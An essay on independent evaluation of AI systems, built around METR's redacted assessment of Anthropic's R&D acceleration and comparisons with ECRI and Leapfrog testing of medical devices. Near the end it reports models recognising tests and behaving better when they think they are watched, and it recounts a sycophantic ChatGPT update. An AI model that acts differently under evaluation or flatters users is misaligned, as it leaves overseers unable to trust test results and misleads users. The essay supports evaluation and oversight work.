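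Such protections would make outside testing safer but would not let testers see more. A person with an account sees only the model's inputs and outputs. They cannot see the developer's logs, its monitoring systems or the models it uses internally, and the developer may change the public version without telling anyone. An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to examine any of this.

### Access by agreement

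*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out AVERI's four assurance levels, which differ partly in how much access the auditor gets. Depending on the level, an auditor may need to interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records.

| Level | Access and evidence | What the auditor can judge | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited period with a system, relying heavily on information from the company | Mainly that system | Yes, as the best of current practice |
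| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access to the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can withstand deception | Whether the company has misled the auditor in a way that matters | Not yet |

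An engineer testing a pump can measure how much fluid comes out without trusting anything the manufacturer says. But an AAL-1 auditor often has to trust the AI company about which model the auditor is testing, what data the company trained it on and whether the logs are complete.

Developers currently decide how much of this to open up. The Frontier Model Forum describes three purposes for which its members bring in outside assessors:

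- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or following its reasoning from the results to the claim that a model is safe.
- Robustness means testing the same claims with methods the assessor has chosen, including attempts to break the safeguards.
- Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

Robustness testing most resembles ECRI's pump testing, while supplementation looks more like the consulting that ECRI's rules forbid. Confirmation can be valuable, but the assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum admits are often hard to provide. Reviewing documents alone is weaker still, because documents describe how safeguards should work rather than how they actually work.

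According to the Forum, developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is sensible if the developer is honest, but a serious weakness is that a dishonest developer that expects bad results can postpone the assessment or narrow its scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly criticizes current practice, in which developers negotiate separate contracts, rarely publish the terms and can influence what the assessor publishes.

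### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 went much deeper than most outside assessments. METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research. It published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and they held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, data on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that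 METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, though press accounts differ.

Some of the most useful information was simple, such as the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. A company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it, so launch dates are a poor guide to what the company can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models, taken alone, could be explained by one jump in ability and otherwise steady progress. With the internal models included, a lasting acceleration is much more likely.

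Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and they confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found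 some of the omissions hard to describe without revealing the omitted information.

METR published an analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The main estimate was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, a year would bring about 13 months of progress at the old rate, and at 2.9, nearly three years. The published figures therefore support the claim that progress sped up, but they leave the size of the speed-up much less certain.

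METR's narrower estimate partly reflects evidence that readers cannot see. They also have to rely heavily on METR for the 80% figure and for its finding that no bottleneck was holding back further acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR was able to criticise Anthropic despite the redactions. In August the company had said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated from the figures there that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review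 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This tested METR's freedom to publish, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and some investors would have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. Nobody yet knows how the arrangement would work in a harder case, such as METR finding that a model about to go on sale was unsafe.

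### Who controls the final text

The terms of such agreements differ widely, even between assessments of the same company.

| Assessment | What the company could do | What the evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with several developers, early 2026 | Remove confidential details, or leave the pilot silently | Publish without the companies' approval |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | Disclose these terms |
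| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Disclose redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but made no redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed only minor wording and some of their methods in response to Anthropic's comments. They had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. The November team saw much more and could publish a smaller share of it. Deeper access will often reduce the share an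 evaluator can publish, and a report without redactions does not show that the evaluator saw everything.

A silent exit can mislead readers in another way. If five companies join a pilot and one leaves after learning that its results are bad, readers see four reassuring results and never hear of the fifth. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR offered companies the option to leave silently partly because its work depends on good relationships with them. Requiring evaluators to publicly name all participants at the start would remove the problem, but fewer companies might then volunteer.

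Mowshowitz reports that Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This should prevent some errors, because one engineer's impression may be wrong. It also gives OpenAI control over facts that nobody has written down, although Apollo is allowed to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

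### Should the evidence be public?

Anthropic's case for redaction is stronger than an ordinary claim of commercial secrecy. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it would help competitors and could also worsen the danger METR was studying. An evaluator can check whether redactions are reasonable. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared redacted and unredacted versions of that earlier report and judged the omissions justified on balance.

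Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, made the opposing case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), six weeks before the November assessment. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on evaluators' opaque judgement. A financial auditor can publish a short opinion because accountants largely agree on how to check a company's books. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so other experts need to see the evidence to find mistakes in the method.

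Both arguments are compatible with showing the full evidence to a small group. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving complete reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, sought similar access on November 27, when he asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. In a reply of the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

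Byrne has the better argument. The stated reason for the redactions was to keep information from other developers, and a committee that kept the document confidential would not give it to them. Leaks are possible, and members of parliament may not have the expertise to judge the data. A second evaluator with METR's access would be better at finding technical errors, and Anthropic could allow that without publishing anything more.

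## Testing products as they are used

An ECRI evaluation starts with a type of product, such as syringe pumps, rather than with one brand. ECRI's experts choose the type by following the industry and noting what members ask about, so they tend to test what hospitals are about to buy. A project engineer drafts the test criteria. ECRI then invites comments from outside experts, usually clinicians who use the device, and from every manufacturer with a product in the category.

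Manufacturers usually lend ECRI the devices it tests. Each manufacturer demonstrates its device and trains ECRI's staff as it would train any new user. ECRI's engineers apply the same test method to every device. If something unexpected happens, they discuss it with the manufacturer and repeat the test if necessary. They then list the device's advantages and disadvantages and give it one to five stars. Five stars mean the device is an excellent choice for most hospitals, and one star means most hospitals would find it unsatisfactory.

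The manufacturer and outside reviewers check the draft's facts and comment on the rating before publication. The clinical reviewers are unpaid, and ECRI's *Thank You To All Our Clinical Reviewers* (2024) lists them by name. A manufacturer can ask for a meeting or take its device back at any point. But ECRI warned in a 2021 leaflet that it would probably finish the evaluation anyway, using the results it had or a device from another source. A manufacturer therefore can't count on keeping a bad result unpublished by withdrawing, as AI developers could in METR's pilot.

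If a test reveals a danger, ECRI checks the finding and publishes it immediately, without waiting for the full evaluation. The dangers can be basic. Soon after opening a laboratory in Malaysia, ECRI tested a Chinese-made infusion pump and found that a user could load it backwards, making it draw blood out of the patient.

ECRI adopted star ratings in 2010, replacing three grades (Preferred, Acceptable and Not Recommended), because devices had improved and hospitals needed finer distinctions. In the first evaluation on the new scale, it rated five portable ventilators by intended use, because the best machine for one job might be a poor choice for another. The uses were moving patients within a hospital, long-term care and disasters with mass casualties.

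### Three rounds of infusion pumps

ECRI has changed its pump tests as pumps have changed. In 2002 it rated 26 general-purpose pumps and found that most were accurate if nurses used them properly. A few had a new dose error reduction system, which warned the user when a programmed dose fell outside set limits. According to Infection Control Today's *ECRI Reveals Which General-Purpose Infusion Pumps Best Ensure Patient Safety* (2002), ECRI advised hospitals to consider only pumps with an effective version of this system for most new purchases, although most of the others were still safe to use.

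By 2012, the pumping mechanism hardly affected the choice of infusion pump. ECRI's *Which Smart Pumps Are Smartest?* (2012) rated six pumps mainly on drug delivery, communication with other systems, analysis of the pump's logs, and ease of use. Security was not a main factor. It judged the Alaris and the Symbiq to be excellent but expensive choices for any hospital. In 2015 the FDA urged hospitals to stop using the Symbiq because an attacker on the hospital's network could have changed the dose.

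In the 2019 evaluation of two syringe pumps, hands-on testing revealed a problem that a specification sheet would not show. Jim Davis, a critical care nurse on ECRI's staff, was programming one of the pumps when it seemed to freeze. It had sounded an alarm because of the position of the syringe clamp, but did not make clear what was wrong or how to fix it. A second tester had the same trouble. Davis said that if he had been treating a critical patient, he would have slammed the pump on the counter and fetched another.

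ECRI's engineers measured how steadily the pumps delivered very low flows, how long the drug took to start reaching the patient, and whether the sensors detected a blocked line. TechNation reported that both pumps generally met these criteria but had safety shortcomings. Entering a dose was confusing on one pump, and the other had no continuous warning that its battery was about to run out. Both could run without their dose limits and not make this clear to the nurse. ECRI did not think these faults were serious enough to advise against buying either pump, but it wanted users to know about them.

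The star ratings of those two pumps are behind the paywall, but one result became public because the manufacturer complained about it. In 2016 ECRI gave B. Braun's redesigned Infusomat Space pump two stars, or "fair". MassDevice's *B. Braun challenges ECRI Institute infusion pump ratings* lists the category scores as "good" for safety, performance, maintenance and interoperability (exchanging data with other systems) and "fair" for workflow.

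If "good" is worth three stars and "fair" two, those five scores average 2.8, so the overall rating was not a simple average. This is defensible, since easy maintenance doesn't make up for a warning that a nurse misreads. But ECRI's stated concern was safety. *Why B. Braun Is in a Spat Over Infusion Pump Ratings* (Crotti, 2016) reports that ECRI found some of the dose warnings unclear and the small screen limiting. It is hard to see why a pump with those problems scored "good" for safety and then lost stars overall.

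B. Braun (2016) objected that a small committee had judged the pump's features case by case, with no specific testing protocol. This was too harsh, because ECRI (2008) had published its criteria for infusion pumps and some notes on how it tested them, although criteria alone don't determine how to score a pump. B. Braun had a better point about the number of testers. The company had asked 100 nurses and anesthesiologists to try the pump. If a screen confuses one nurse in ten, two testers have an 81% chance of missing the problem, while 22 testers have a 10% chance.

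B. Braun also noted that two rival pumps with good ECRI ratings were later subject to import bans, recalls or withdrawal, affecting more than 200,000 devices. Testing a few new units for a few days will not reveal a part that cracks after two years.

### What manufacturers add to a test

B. Braun's rating stood despite the complaint, but manufacturers' comments can still make the results more accurate. A manufacturer will notice if the engineers tested old software or missed a setting, and an evaluator that published such a mistake would mislead its members and might face a lawsuit.

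The corrections tend to favor the manufacturer, however, because a company has no reason to point out mistakes that raised its star rating. The outside clinicians can correct some of these mistakes, but they review a text rather than repeat the tests.

Retesting can add a similar bias. Suppose a pump passes a certain test 70% of the time. If ECRI tests it once, the pump has a 30% chance of failing. If ECRI repeats only failed tests and accepts a pass on the second try, that chance drops to 9%, although the pump is no better. ECRI's leaflet does not explain how ECRI treats conflicting results. A fair rule would be to repeat passed tests as often as failed ones, or to report every attempt.

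Training also affects the results, though less obviously. ECRI's staff learn each device from the manufacturer's trainers, whereas a nurse on a night shift may have learned it from a colleague in five minutes. The evaluation therefore measures how the product works for someone who has been trained well.

AI evaluators could still let manufacturers review drafts, but publish the company's comments beside the final text and list the resulting changes. Readers could then see whether the company had corrected a fact or persuaded the evaluator to soften a conclusion.

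### Leapfrog's test of order-entry software

ECRI usually tests a product before a hospital has customized it. This works for a pump, but the same version of hospital software can behave very differently in two hospitals. The closest medical precedent for testing a system in use is Leapfrog's test of order-entry software, which doctors use to prescribe drugs and which warns them about dangerous orders.

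The hospital downloads a set of fictional patients, with ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results, and admits them to its live records system. A clinician then prescribes drugs for them. Many of the orders are dangerous, and almost all of these copy real cases in which patients were injured or died. The clinician records whether the software warns about each order or blocks it. The score is the share of dangerous orders that the software catches, excluding orders for drugs that the hospital does not stock.

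*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed results from 2,314 hospitals between 2009 and 2018. The average score rose from 53.9% to 65.6%, which means that in 2018 the average hospital's software still let about a third of the dangerous orders through without a warning. Scores rose from 69.8% to 85.6% on simple checks, such as those for allergies, and from 29.6% to 46.1% on checks that require the software to combine a drug with other facts about the patient, such as kidney function.

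Hospitals as a whole would probably have scored lower, because the test is voluntary and careful hospitals are more likely to take it. The trend is also hard to interpret because the number of participating hospitals grew from 157 to 1,812. If the keenest hospitals joined first, those that stayed improved by more than the averages suggest.

Average scores ranged from 53.4% to 67.4% across vendors, but the choice of vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation between hospitals. Each of the nine leading systems had at least one hospital with a perfect score. Hospitals could not have used the study to pick a system, because the researchers' data agreement required them to hide the vendors' names.

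Many hospitals buy a drug database from one company and connect it to a records system from another. A later study, *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026), tested one such database, Medi-Span, separately from hospitals' own settings. The researchers ran Leapfrog's test with every alert switched on and compared the results with those of the hospitals that used Medi-Span in 2018.

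| Dangerous order | Database with all alerts on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 100% | 96.6% |
| Drug given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Two drugs that interact | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's illness | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| All orders tested | 94% | 65.7% |
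| Orders that could kill | 100% | 81.2% |

Hospitals using the same database scored between 24% and 100%. Across 358 hospitals over three years, the records vendor explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores. This is far less than the 2020 figure, perhaps because all these hospitals used the same database and more than three-quarters also had the same records vendor.

Two of the five people who wrote the study work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span, and the conclusion that hospitals' choices matter most suits the company. The 94% is also not a realistic target, because a system with every alert on would interrupt doctors so often that they would learn to click past the warnings. Hospitals have good reasons to switch some alerts off, but the average hospital had apparently switched off too many, since nearly one in five potentially fatal orders produced no warning.

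Hospitals run the test on themselves, and Leapfrog publishes results from its survey, so hospitals have an incentive to cheat. Leapfrog includes harmless control orders to catch hospitals that report warnings for everything. It also limits the test to six hours and draws a slightly different set of orders for each hospital. It disqualifies fewer than 1% of hospitals a year for running over time or reporting too many warnings on harmless orders.

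These precautions don't stop a hospital from switching on extra alerts just for the day of the test, or the clinician from recording a warning that never appeared. Repeat tests by outsiders at a random sample of hospitals, like the re-checks in Gujarat, would catch some of this, but neither study mentions any.

Doctors' ratings of software are not a good substitute for testing it, because doctors notice slow and awkward software but cannot easily notice a warning that fails to appear. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) compared test scores at 112 hospitals with ratings of the software by 5,689 doctors. The scores ranged from 30% to 97%, but a rating one point better on a five-point scale was associated with a score only 1.1 percentage points higher.

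Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024, and recent scores average about 75%, according to Co and colleagues. Leapfrog has revised the content and scoring since 2019, so this average is not directly comparable with the earlier figures. It dropped the allergy questions because nearly every hospital was getting them right. AI evaluators face the same problem when models master a benchmark. They can sensibly drop the easy questions too, as long as someone occasionally checks that models can still answer them.

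### How ECRI tested chatbots

ECRI's tests of chatbots, which informed its list of health technology hazards for 2026, were much less formal than its pump evaluations. ECRI deliberately tested only general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. It left out products made for medicine, such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors.

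The most striking error was about electrosurgery, in which a surgeon cuts tissue with an electric current that leaves the body through a large pad on the patient's skin, called the return electrode. ECRI asked whether the pad could go over the shoulder blade, and one chatbot said it could. The pad may make poor contact over a bony area, and the current then concentrates in a small patch and burns the skin. Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* reports that chatbots had also suggested wrong diagnoses and unnecessary tests, promoted poor medical supplies and invented body parts.

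The electrode question was a good choice because a new nurse might ask it, but few general tests of medical knowledge would include it. ECRI could write the question because it has investigated operating-room burns for decades.

The tests are weak evidence about chatbots in general. ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) does not give the number of questions, the number of attempts or the share of wrong answers. It also does not name the chatbot that failed, because ECRI's policy is not to cover particular brands in the list. A hospital therefore cannot learn from it how often such errors happen or which chatbot makes the fewest.

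ECRI could test chatbots with the method it uses for pumps. It could work with nurses and engineers to write 200 questions, and invite developers to comment on the method without seeing the questions. It could then put the questions to every chatbot and publish the scores. Keeping the questions secret would avoid the doubts that surrounded FrontierMath.

### Answers that vary and models that change

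A pump with the same settings should deliver nearly the same dose every time, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Most products add some randomness on purpose, and switching it off doesn't remove all the variation. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because of how servers group users' requests, which slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. The company removed the effect by rewriting parts of the software, but an outside tester cannot do this to someone else's service.

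A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. If a chatbot gives the dangerous answer about the electrode 5% of the time, a tester who asks once has a 95% chance of missing it. The tester would need to ask 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Leapfrog's method is useful here because it reports a proportion across many orders instead of a pass or a fail. An AI evaluator should also repeat each question and report how often the model gets it wrong, particularly for errors that could kill.

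The product may also change after the test. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, making it so sycophantic that it praised harmful ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. A hospital that had approved ChatGPT in March would have had a different product under the same name in late April.

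Performance can change even when the model does not. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to one Claude model. Anthropic admitted that its own evaluations had not detected the decline users were reporting.

Classen and colleagues advise hospitals to test their order-entry software at least once a year and after every upgrade. For AI, the useful part of that advice is testing after every upgrade, but the hospital has to know when one has happened. Contracts could require vendors to give notice of upgrades and keep the old version available for a time. Hospitals or evaluators could also run a short set of secret questions every night. At an assumed two cents an answer, asking 200 questions ten times each would cost $40. A sudden change in the score would show that the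 product needed a full retest, even if the vendor hadn't announced an upgrade.

Full evaluations also need to be faster. ECRI now offers members on-demand evaluations in "days, not months", which would suit AI products better than its traditional schedule. Every published rating should include the product version tested, the test date, and probably an expiry date.

### Local validation

Local validation means testing a system on the data, staff and workflow of the place that will use it. One American example involves a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model was made by Epic, the largest vendor of hospital records software. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues checked it against about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts on 18% of all stays. The model performed much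 worse than hospitals had expected from Epic's own figures.

The people who use a system can matter as much as the patients. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do. Language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who didn't use them. Some users left out important symptoms and others didn't act on a correct suggestion, and a test of the model alone would have missed nearly all of these failures.

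Settings are a third source of variation. A hospital that installs an AI tool chooses the confidence threshold for alerts, the records the tool can read and the instructions it gets. Medi-Span's scores show how much such choices can change a result, and the choices are easier to get wrong when the tool is new.

Leapfrog's test could serve as a model for testing AI scribes. A hospital would play recordings of staged consultations to the scribe it actually uses, with its own templates and microphones. The patient would mention a penicillin allergy in passing in one recording and correct a dose halfway through another. Other recordings, like Leapfrog's control orders, would contain nothing unusual, so that the hospital could check whether the scribe invented a finding. An outside body would make new recordings each year and keep them secret until the test.

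The hospital could test its human reviewers too. Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, has pointed out that requiring a doctor to look at every AI-read X-ray does not show how often the doctor catches a serious mistake. The hospital could measure this by adding known errors to a training session, or to live work with a safeguard that stops them before they reach a patient.

Small hospitals will struggle to measure a tool's accuracy precisely because they have few cases. If a tool catches 20 of a hospital's 25 sepsis cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports Schabacker's advice to ask who else uses a device and whether those hospitals are comparable. A small hospital can use evidence from one with similar patients, staff and routines. It can then keep its own test for problems that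 show up in a few dozen cases, such as a tool that reads the wrong field in the records.

### The FDA contract

On November 18, 2026, Schabacker announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use. ECRI (2026) confirmed the award on December 3. According to Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026), the work will involve a group of American hospitals, more than 12 months of data from devices in use, public dashboards and independent evaluation reports.

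Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed studies that did not name the product, but even if ten times as many devices had outcome evidence, they would make up about 2% of the total.

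Yesil describes the project as a nationwide system that will monitor AI in real time. Schabacker described it more modestly, as a framework that hospitals would help to build, and did not give the contract's value or timetable. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. If the 12 months of data collection start then, the first full results will arrive in spring 2028, and by then vendors will have updated or replaced many of the devices.

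The hospitals that join will probably have better data and more engineers than average, so the results may overstate how well the products work, as Leapfrog's did. The contract covers only medical devices, so it excludes general chatbots, which worried ECRI most, and probably many AI scribes. But the public dashboards will be outside ECRI's paywall.

Measuring performance continuously is hard because it requires knowing the right answer. A hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, but may not learn for years whether an AI tool missed a small tumor. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research on detecting changes in a device's inputs as well as in its results. A new scanner or an older group of patients would show up in the inputs immediately. The hospital would then know to check whether the tool has got worse, which the change alone does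 not prove.

### Models that recognize tests

A pump can't detect that it is being tested, but some AI models can, so they might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of real conversations and tests from 61 datasets. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

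There is evidence that some models behave differently when they recognize a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, reduced the rate of such actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to reason that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

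Anthropic found something similar that month in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the conversations in one set of automated audits, the model's output included a suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers weakened the model's internal signals for recognizing tests, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

This is probably a minor problem for an AI scribe. A scribe that records the wrong dose does so by mistake and would make the same mistake in a test. The danger is greater when an evaluator tests whether a model would deceive its users or resist correction, because such a model would have a reason to hide it.

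Leapfrog's fictional patients suggest a partial remedy. The clinician knows they are fictional, but the software receives them by the same route as real ones, with complete records and with orders copied from real accidents. AI evaluators could likewise build tests from real cases, enter them through the deployer's own system and scatter them among ordinary work. Medical researchers already test doctors this way, sending actors who pose as patients, with the clinic's consent but without telling the doctor which visits are staged.

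Watching real use, as ECRI plans to do for the FDA, avoids the problem because there is no test to recognize. This works for common errors that a hospital can recover from. Evaluators can't wait for real use to find out whether a new model would help someone attack a power grid, so for such dangers they have to make their tests more convincing or look inside the model for signs that it is distinguishing the test from real use.

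## Collecting and investigating incident reports

Anyone, including patients and manufacturers, can report a faulty medical device to ECRI's Problem Reporting Network free of charge. Suppose a nurse finds that an infusion pump has given a patient four hours' worth of a drug in one hour, without causing harm. The nurse takes the pump out of use, and the hospital's risk department fills in ECRI's online form.

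In 2007, ECRI would log such a report, and its scientists and engineers would discuss it at a weekly triage meeting, as the ECRI engineer Albert de Richemond explained in Olympio and Morell. They tried to judge whether the pump had failed at random or whether the same thing was likely to happen again and hurt someone. If they could offer guidance, they sent the hospital their findings. If not, they watched for similar reports. ECRI now says that its clinical and engineering experts investigate every submission and tell the submitter what they found.

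If ECRI thinks the pump is hazardous, it informs the manufacturer and encourages it to fix the problem, without revealing who reported it unless that person agrees. According to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*, ECRI also adds the report to its databases and may publish an alert. It sends full hazard reports, which include advice for users on reducing the risk, to hospitals, manufacturers and regulators. ECRI also draws on these reports for its annual hazard lists.

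A hospital with one malfunctioning pump can't tell whether the cause is bad luck or a design fault, but an organization that receives reports from ten hospitals often can. Someone still has to connect the reports, though, and the FDA already had five reports of scorched mattresses when the baby in Minneapolis was burned. ECRI also has the advantage of replying to the people who report incidents. De Richemond wrote that most government systems gave the reporter no direct feedback, and people who hear nothing back have little reason to report again.

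Many problems are never reported. According to TechNation, staff may be busy with a patient, not know how to report, see little point if nobody was hurt, mean to do it later and forget, or fear punishment. Mairead Smith, an ECRI engineer, told TechNation that "reporting needs to be as easy as possible", and the magazine recommends a form with few required fields and space for a description. But someone investigating a pump incident, for example, will want to know the pump's software version, its settings and which tubing the nurse used. ECRI can ask for those details later because its network is confidential rather than anonymous, so it knows whom to call.

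### ISMP's medication-error program

ISMP runs a similar service, the National Medication Errors Reporting Program, which grew out of Michael Cohen's column. Its staff read reports from pharmacists, nurses and others, contact the senders if necessary, pass information to the FDA, and publish the lessons without naming anyone.

ISMP's evidence is usually easier to obtain than ECRI's. An engineer may need the pump itself to find out why it ran too fast, but a photograph of two vials with nearly identical labels is enough to show the hazard. ISMP can therefore act on a single near miss.

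Reports of near misses can lead to a fix before anyone dies and without an estimate of how often the error happens. By June 2015, the FDA had received 50 reports of confusion between Brintellix, an antidepressant, and Brilinta, which prevents blood clots. None indicated that a patient had taken the wrong drug. The next year, the antidepressant's makers renamed it Trintellix.

### What the 2005 law protects

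A promise of confidentiality may not hold in a lawsuit, because a patient's lawyer can ask a court to order disclosure. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs), gives hospitals stronger protection.

A PSO's main activity must be improving patient safety, and it must have contracts with more than one health provider, so that it can compare them. Health insurers cannot be PSOs. The law protects "patient safety work product", which includes information that a provider assembles and sends to a PSO, and the PSO's own analysis. With narrow exceptions, nobody can obtain this material by subpoena, use it as evidence in a malpractice case or get it through a freedom-of-information request. Hospitals may not punish staff for reporting to a PSO in good faith.

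In principle, the privilege protects the discussion of an accident but not the facts. It does not cover patients' original medical records, or information that the hospital collects separately for other purposes. A patient injured by a pump can still get the chart, question the nurse under oath and hire an expert to examine the pump, but can't get the hospital's candid analysis of why the injury happened.

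In practice the two are hard to separate, especially when a state requires hospitals to write incident reports. In 2014, in a case about a patient who died after spinal surgery, Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not cover a type of incident report that state rules required. Two years later it softened this position, saying that courts should review a hospital's protected files only if the hospital had not met its state reporting duties. Florida's Supreme Court sided with patients in 2017 because voters had added a right to records of "adverse medical incidents" to the state constitution. In 2024 a federal appeals court took a broader view of the privilege, holding that a hospital does not lose it just by also using a document for another purpose.

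A cautious hospital therefore has to keep two sets of records, one for the state and one for the PSO, and a judge may still disagree with how it divided them. This is a considerable burden, even though the law was meant to make reporting easier.

The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 97% considered it valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent further accidents. These figures reflect the opinions of hospitals that chose to join and don't measure how much harm was prevented. But hospitals can leave at any time, so those that stay presumably find the service useful.

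The national part of the plan has gone worse. Congress wanted PSOs to pool de-identified data in a network of databases, but the network didn't open until 2019. Contributing is voluntary, and PSOs have to convert reports into standard forms that many hospitals don't use. In 2025 the inspector general was still criticizing mismatched definitions and withheld data, and the cuts at AHRQ make quick improvement unlikely.

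### Why report counts are not rates

Even a perfect national database would not show how often accidents happen, because people report only some of them. In 2012 the inspector general compared hospitals' incident reports with a review of Medicare patients' records and found that the hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed patients.

Incident report counts can be misleading. Suppose hospitals use two AI scribes, and staff notice or report only a few of the scribes' serious errors.

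| Illustrative example | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Serious errors | 400 | 200 |
| True error rate | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Share of errors reported | 10% | 4% |
| Reports received | 40 | 8 |
| Reports per 10,000 visits | 4 | 4 |

Scribe A has five times as many reports, although scribe B makes mistakes two and a half times as often. Dividing by the number of visits still misleads, because it makes the two look equally safe. If the hospitals that use scribe B then train their staff to report as diligently as those that use scribe A, reports about scribe B will rise from eight to 20, and it will seem to have got worse.

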